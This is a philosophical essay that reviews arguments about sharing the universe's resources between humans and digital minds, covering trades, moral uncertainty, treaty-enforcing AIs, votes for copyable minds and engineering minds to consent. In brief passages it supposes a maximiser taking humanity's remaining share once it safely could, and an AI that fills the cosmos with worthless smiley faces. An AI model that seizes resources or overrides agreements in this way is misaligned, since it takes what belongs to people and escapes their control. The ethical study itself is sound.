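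Two groups that each want as much as possible of different things can still gain from cooperating if the same matter can serve both. Suppose hedonists care only about bliss and another group only about wisdom. If they split the universe equally, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they can instead fill it with beings who are 80% as blissful and 80% as wise as possible, each gets 80%. Forethought doubts such opportunities are common, because the best use of matter for one purpose is probably very specific and unlike the best use for another.

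This is also a problem for total utilitarians, because humans may not be their only rivals. Policy C assigns 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries as if everyone agreed which minds those were. Hedonists would want minds in bliss, while others would want minds with satisfied preferences or great achievements. If ten such groups divided the non-human share equally, and none of them cared about the others' minds, each would lose 90% of what it hoped for, far more than the 0.01% left for humans. Baum and Owe suggest giving different factions their own parts of the cosmos, which might prevent conflict but would not avoid this loss.

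### If creating hedonium is bad

The arithmetic so far assumes that humans don't mind what happens outside their share. Suppose Ruth has logarithmic preferences but also finds hedonium grotesque, with each additional galaxy of it equally bad to her. If a universe full of hedonium would count as −10 on a scale where policy A is 100, policy C is worth about 78 to her, and she might still accept it. If it would count as −100, C is worth about −12. She would then prefer humanity to stay as it is now, and would accept a larger preserve only if it left much less room for hedonium.

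Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on some environmentalist views, settling other star systems would be a catastrophe, and the only good outcome might be to leave most of the cosmos alone. Baum and Owe reply that Earth is clearly more valuable than any known dead planet. Since turning Earth into a dead planet would be terrible, they think turning dead planets into Earths, or into something better, would be good. But someone can value both life on Earth and untouched places, just as a person can love cities without wanting to build one in Antarctica. Baum and Owe also suggest preserves around other planets that have life or special significance, though this wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants the whole cosmos left alone.

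A compromise could do more for anyone who fears that trying to make hedonium would create suffering by mistake. Shulman and Bostrom want any agreement to include measures against producing extremely bad lives, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off, because such lives are terrible on nearly every moral view.

### Moral uncertainty

Someone who isn't sure whether total utilitarianism is true might divide resources as a hedge. Suppose Omar is 80% confident in a human-centred view with logarithmic preferences, and 20% confident in total utilitarianism. He can score each policy on both views and weight the scores by his confidence. He could give the best policy on each view 100 points, or he could use a much larger scale for total utilitarianism, perhaps a million times larger, on the grounds that far more is at stake if it is true.

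| Policy | Human-centred view | Total utilitarianism | Weighted score, equal stakes | Weighted score, utilitarian stakes a million times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20,000,000 |
| C | 88 | 99.99 | 90.4 | 19,998,070 |

With equal stakes, Omar should choose C, even if we swap his 80% and 20%. With unequal stakes, he should choose B, even though he thinks total utilitarianism is probably false. Shulman and Bostrom mention both kinds of result but find it more plausible that uncertainty should lead us to set something aside for humans. They don't settle how to compare the stakes.

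Moorhouse and MacAskill have a good objection to equal stakes, though they may look fair. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view that wants as much value as possible, the best achievable future turned out to be a billion times better. If we always give the best future 100 points, saving one planet then gets a billionth of the points it got before. The view would lose almost all its influence over decisions about that planet because of a discovery in astronomy, which seems absurd.

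Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give such views more influence, but those methods give different results. Their example compares a safe option that will probably lead to common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Giving extinction and the best future the same scores on every view strongly favours the safe option. Scaling the views so that their scores vary equally across possible outcomes only slightly favours the safe option. Matching the views in pairs, using the outcomes on which they seem to agree, strongly favours the gamble. So moral uncertainty doesn't automatically support policy C.

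Baum and Owe add a more practical reason to hedge, that the optimisation might fail. If an AI meant to maximise happiness filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, Earth would still have its value. This should reassure most people, but not a utilitarian who maximises expected welfare, since even a small chance of enough bliss could outweigh the value of keeping Earth.

### Bargains between people with different values

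People who are sure of their own values can still agree on a division as a trade. In an example from Forethought, a majority with common-sense values takes the Milky Way, a minority of total utilitarians takes all the other galaxies, and both get close to the best future they could have. The minority can start with few resources, just as a rich collector with only a small part of the world's wealth can acquire most of the Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, because their owners would rather have the money.

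Such trades need reliable contracts, which advanced AI might help provide. They also need power to be spread widely enough that people with different values have something to bargain with. Majority rule could also prevent a trade. If most people found hedonium distasteful, they could ban it in every galaxy while giving up almost nothing themselves, and the minority would lose nearly everything it cared about. Threats to create things that others hate, such as dolorium, could make bargaining worse than having no contact. Even so, Forethought thinks we should aim to give a small share of resources to people whose values are easy to satisfy, because everyone else would lose so little.

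### Why a strict maximiser would give up even one galaxy

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Olle Häggström imagines Bostrom making the final choice between a universe that is all hedonium and one with a preserve in the Milky Way. The two options differ only within the Milky Way, where choosing the preserve might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström argues that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would be far worse than anything anyone has ever done on Earth. He adds that the hedonium elsewhere would not excuse it, just as a murderer can't defend himself by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are still alive.

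Häggström admits that he would also prefer to keep the preserve, and denies only that someone who chose it could claim to place great weight on morality. His objection seems right in the case he describes. If the Milky Way were the only galaxy within reach, nobody would call it a small sacrifice for humans to let half of it be converted, or for utilitarians to leave it all unconverted. It is hard to see why the existence of other galaxies should change what we owe to the beings who could live in this one.

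The fraction does matter when the maximiser needs other people's cooperation. Suppose that insisting on policy B has a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of provoking a war that leaves nothing for anyone. A utilitarian would do better to accept policy C, which guarantees 99.99% of the resources. The same is true whenever the chance of getting B is below 99.99%. Baum and Owe think disagreements about the cosmos could lead to war, so they regard the division as a political compromise as well as a moral one. They have some sympathy for optimising everything and say they can't definitively reject it.

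This reply works only while humans have some power to refuse. If a maximiser could safely take the last 0.01%, its only selfish or utilitarian reason to leave it alone would be the value of being known to keep agreements.

### Whether the division would last

Bostrom and Shulman worry that wars, revolutions and seizures of property could keep happening at their usual rate, but measured in time as digital minds experience it. If digital minds live a thousand times faster than humans and have one major upheaval per century of their own time, a human would live through ten upheavals a year and 800 in an eighty-year life. Even if humans had a 99% chance of keeping their share each time, they would have only about a 0.03% chance of keeping it through all 800. Distance doesn't solve the problem, because a society that controls most of the resources in space could eventually overpower one that doesn't.

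One possible safeguard is the "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement permanently. Its builders could copy it exactly, so its commitment needn't weaken over generations. The two sides could build it together, but if one side is much more sophisticated, it might hide a flaw that the other can't find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated side could design the bot and the more sophisticated side could inspect it. Humans would probably be the less sophisticated side, and might not be able to design a capable enough bot.

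A permanent treaty would also make its mistakes permanent. Bostrom and Shulman themselves advise against making too many irreversible choices early, so protecting humans forever is in some tension with leaving room to learn. The optimised minds could need protection too. Baum and Owe point out that later research might find an even better way to arrange matter, which would put the first generation of optimised minds in the position that humans are in now. They suggest leaving that generation in place as well and using the improved design only farther out in space.

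Shulman and Bostrom propose a different safeguard, in which humans would help to create a very large majority of digital minds who live well, want to keep the arrangement, and design their successors to want the same. This majority's support would keep humans safe. That is probably more stable than relying on a small human army, but it requires someone to decide what the digital minds will want.

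### Incomes and votes for minds that can copy themselves

Humans could lose their share through ordinary politics, without anyone breaking an agreement. Suppose a government spends $100 trillion a year on a universal basic income of $10,000 for each of ten billion people. If a trillion digital minds then qualify, each recipient gets about $99. That might be plenty for a digital mind that costs $50 a year to run, but a human would starve. If the government instead spent the money to buy the most years of life, humans would get nothing, because $10,000 would support one human for a year or one digital mind for two hundred years.

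Voting raises the same problem, because if every human and digital mind had one vote, those ten billion humans would have less than 1% of the total. The digital majority could change the tax system, the basic income and the laws that protect human property. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this could be a catastrophe for anyone who thinks human values are especially important. They also think giving digital minds too few rights could be a catastrophe, since people might then own them and treat them like any other software.

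Shulman and Bostrom look for rules for digital minds that we would also accept for ourselves. They use two principles, which together say that minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came into existence. They ask what would happen if humans could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. We would probably limit how many babies people could make, or require parents to put up enough money to support each one. If people could make adult copies of themselves, we might require them to share their vote with the copies. Applying the same rules to digital minds wouldn't discriminate against them for being digital.

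The limit on numbers seems fairer than the shared vote. Under the shared vote, copies that went on to live separate lives would each have only a small part of a vote, as with Schwitzgebel and Garza's fission-fusion monster, although none of them had chosen to exist. A human child grows up to have a full vote without taking any of its parents' votes. Bostrom and Shulman answer that beings with equal moral status may still need different treatment for practical reasons, for instance to discourage illegal mass copying. That is a reason to punish whoever makes the copies, but a weaker reason to give the copies less of a say. If people had to secure an income and a vote for every new mind before creating it, both the humans and the copies would be protected, although a happy population would grow more slowly.

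Rules about future copying also don't determine what humans may keep once most of the population is digital. Some people would defend human privileges by appealing to community, since most countries help their own citizens before poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom reply that an AI assistant or colleague might be more a part of our community than a human stranger on the other side of the world. Like Shiller, they also worry that such privileges resemble racism. They are more sympathetic to comparing humans with minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Most people think a society may protect such groups even when the money could produce more welfare elsewhere.

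### Designing minds to agree

Digital minds designed to support human privileges may sincerely approve of those privileges. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether designing minds this way would be wrong even if the result was good for everyone. Parents teach children to respect their elders, but many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to be respectful, because the child's own mind would have no part in the process.

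Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies. First, a human child's wishes have a natural default, but someone has to choose what an AI will want, so it seems reasonable to choose something with good results. Second, an engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflicted with the engineered ones, and might suffer from guilt or frustration. Designers could perhaps avoid this in a digital mind by making its wishes consistent and by adding respect for humans in a way that interfered little with the rest of its life.

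The second reply is stronger. Having to choose a mind's preferences doesn't entitle us to choose the ones that benefit us. Parents have to choose a school for their child, but they shouldn't pick one because it trains children to hand over their wages to their parents. The human privileges in policy C are easier to defend because a digital mind gives up almost nothing if it lives well among 99.99% of the universe's resources and is content for humans to keep the rest.

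The same design methods could produce minds that consent to much worse treatment. Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent doesn't reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, because its makers may have engineered that consent. If employers wanted unusually compliant workers, one compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. So they think we should design AIs that would approve of having been created, but shouldn't create miserable minds even if those minds would approve.

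If designers can make digital minds approve of any arrangement, that approval can't show that the arrangement is fair. It would make policy C more stable, but the case for C would have to rest on how well the digital minds live and how little humans take from them. One test is to reverse the roles. If digital minds engineered our children to be content with 99.99% of the universe, many people might object to the engineering even if they accepted the share.
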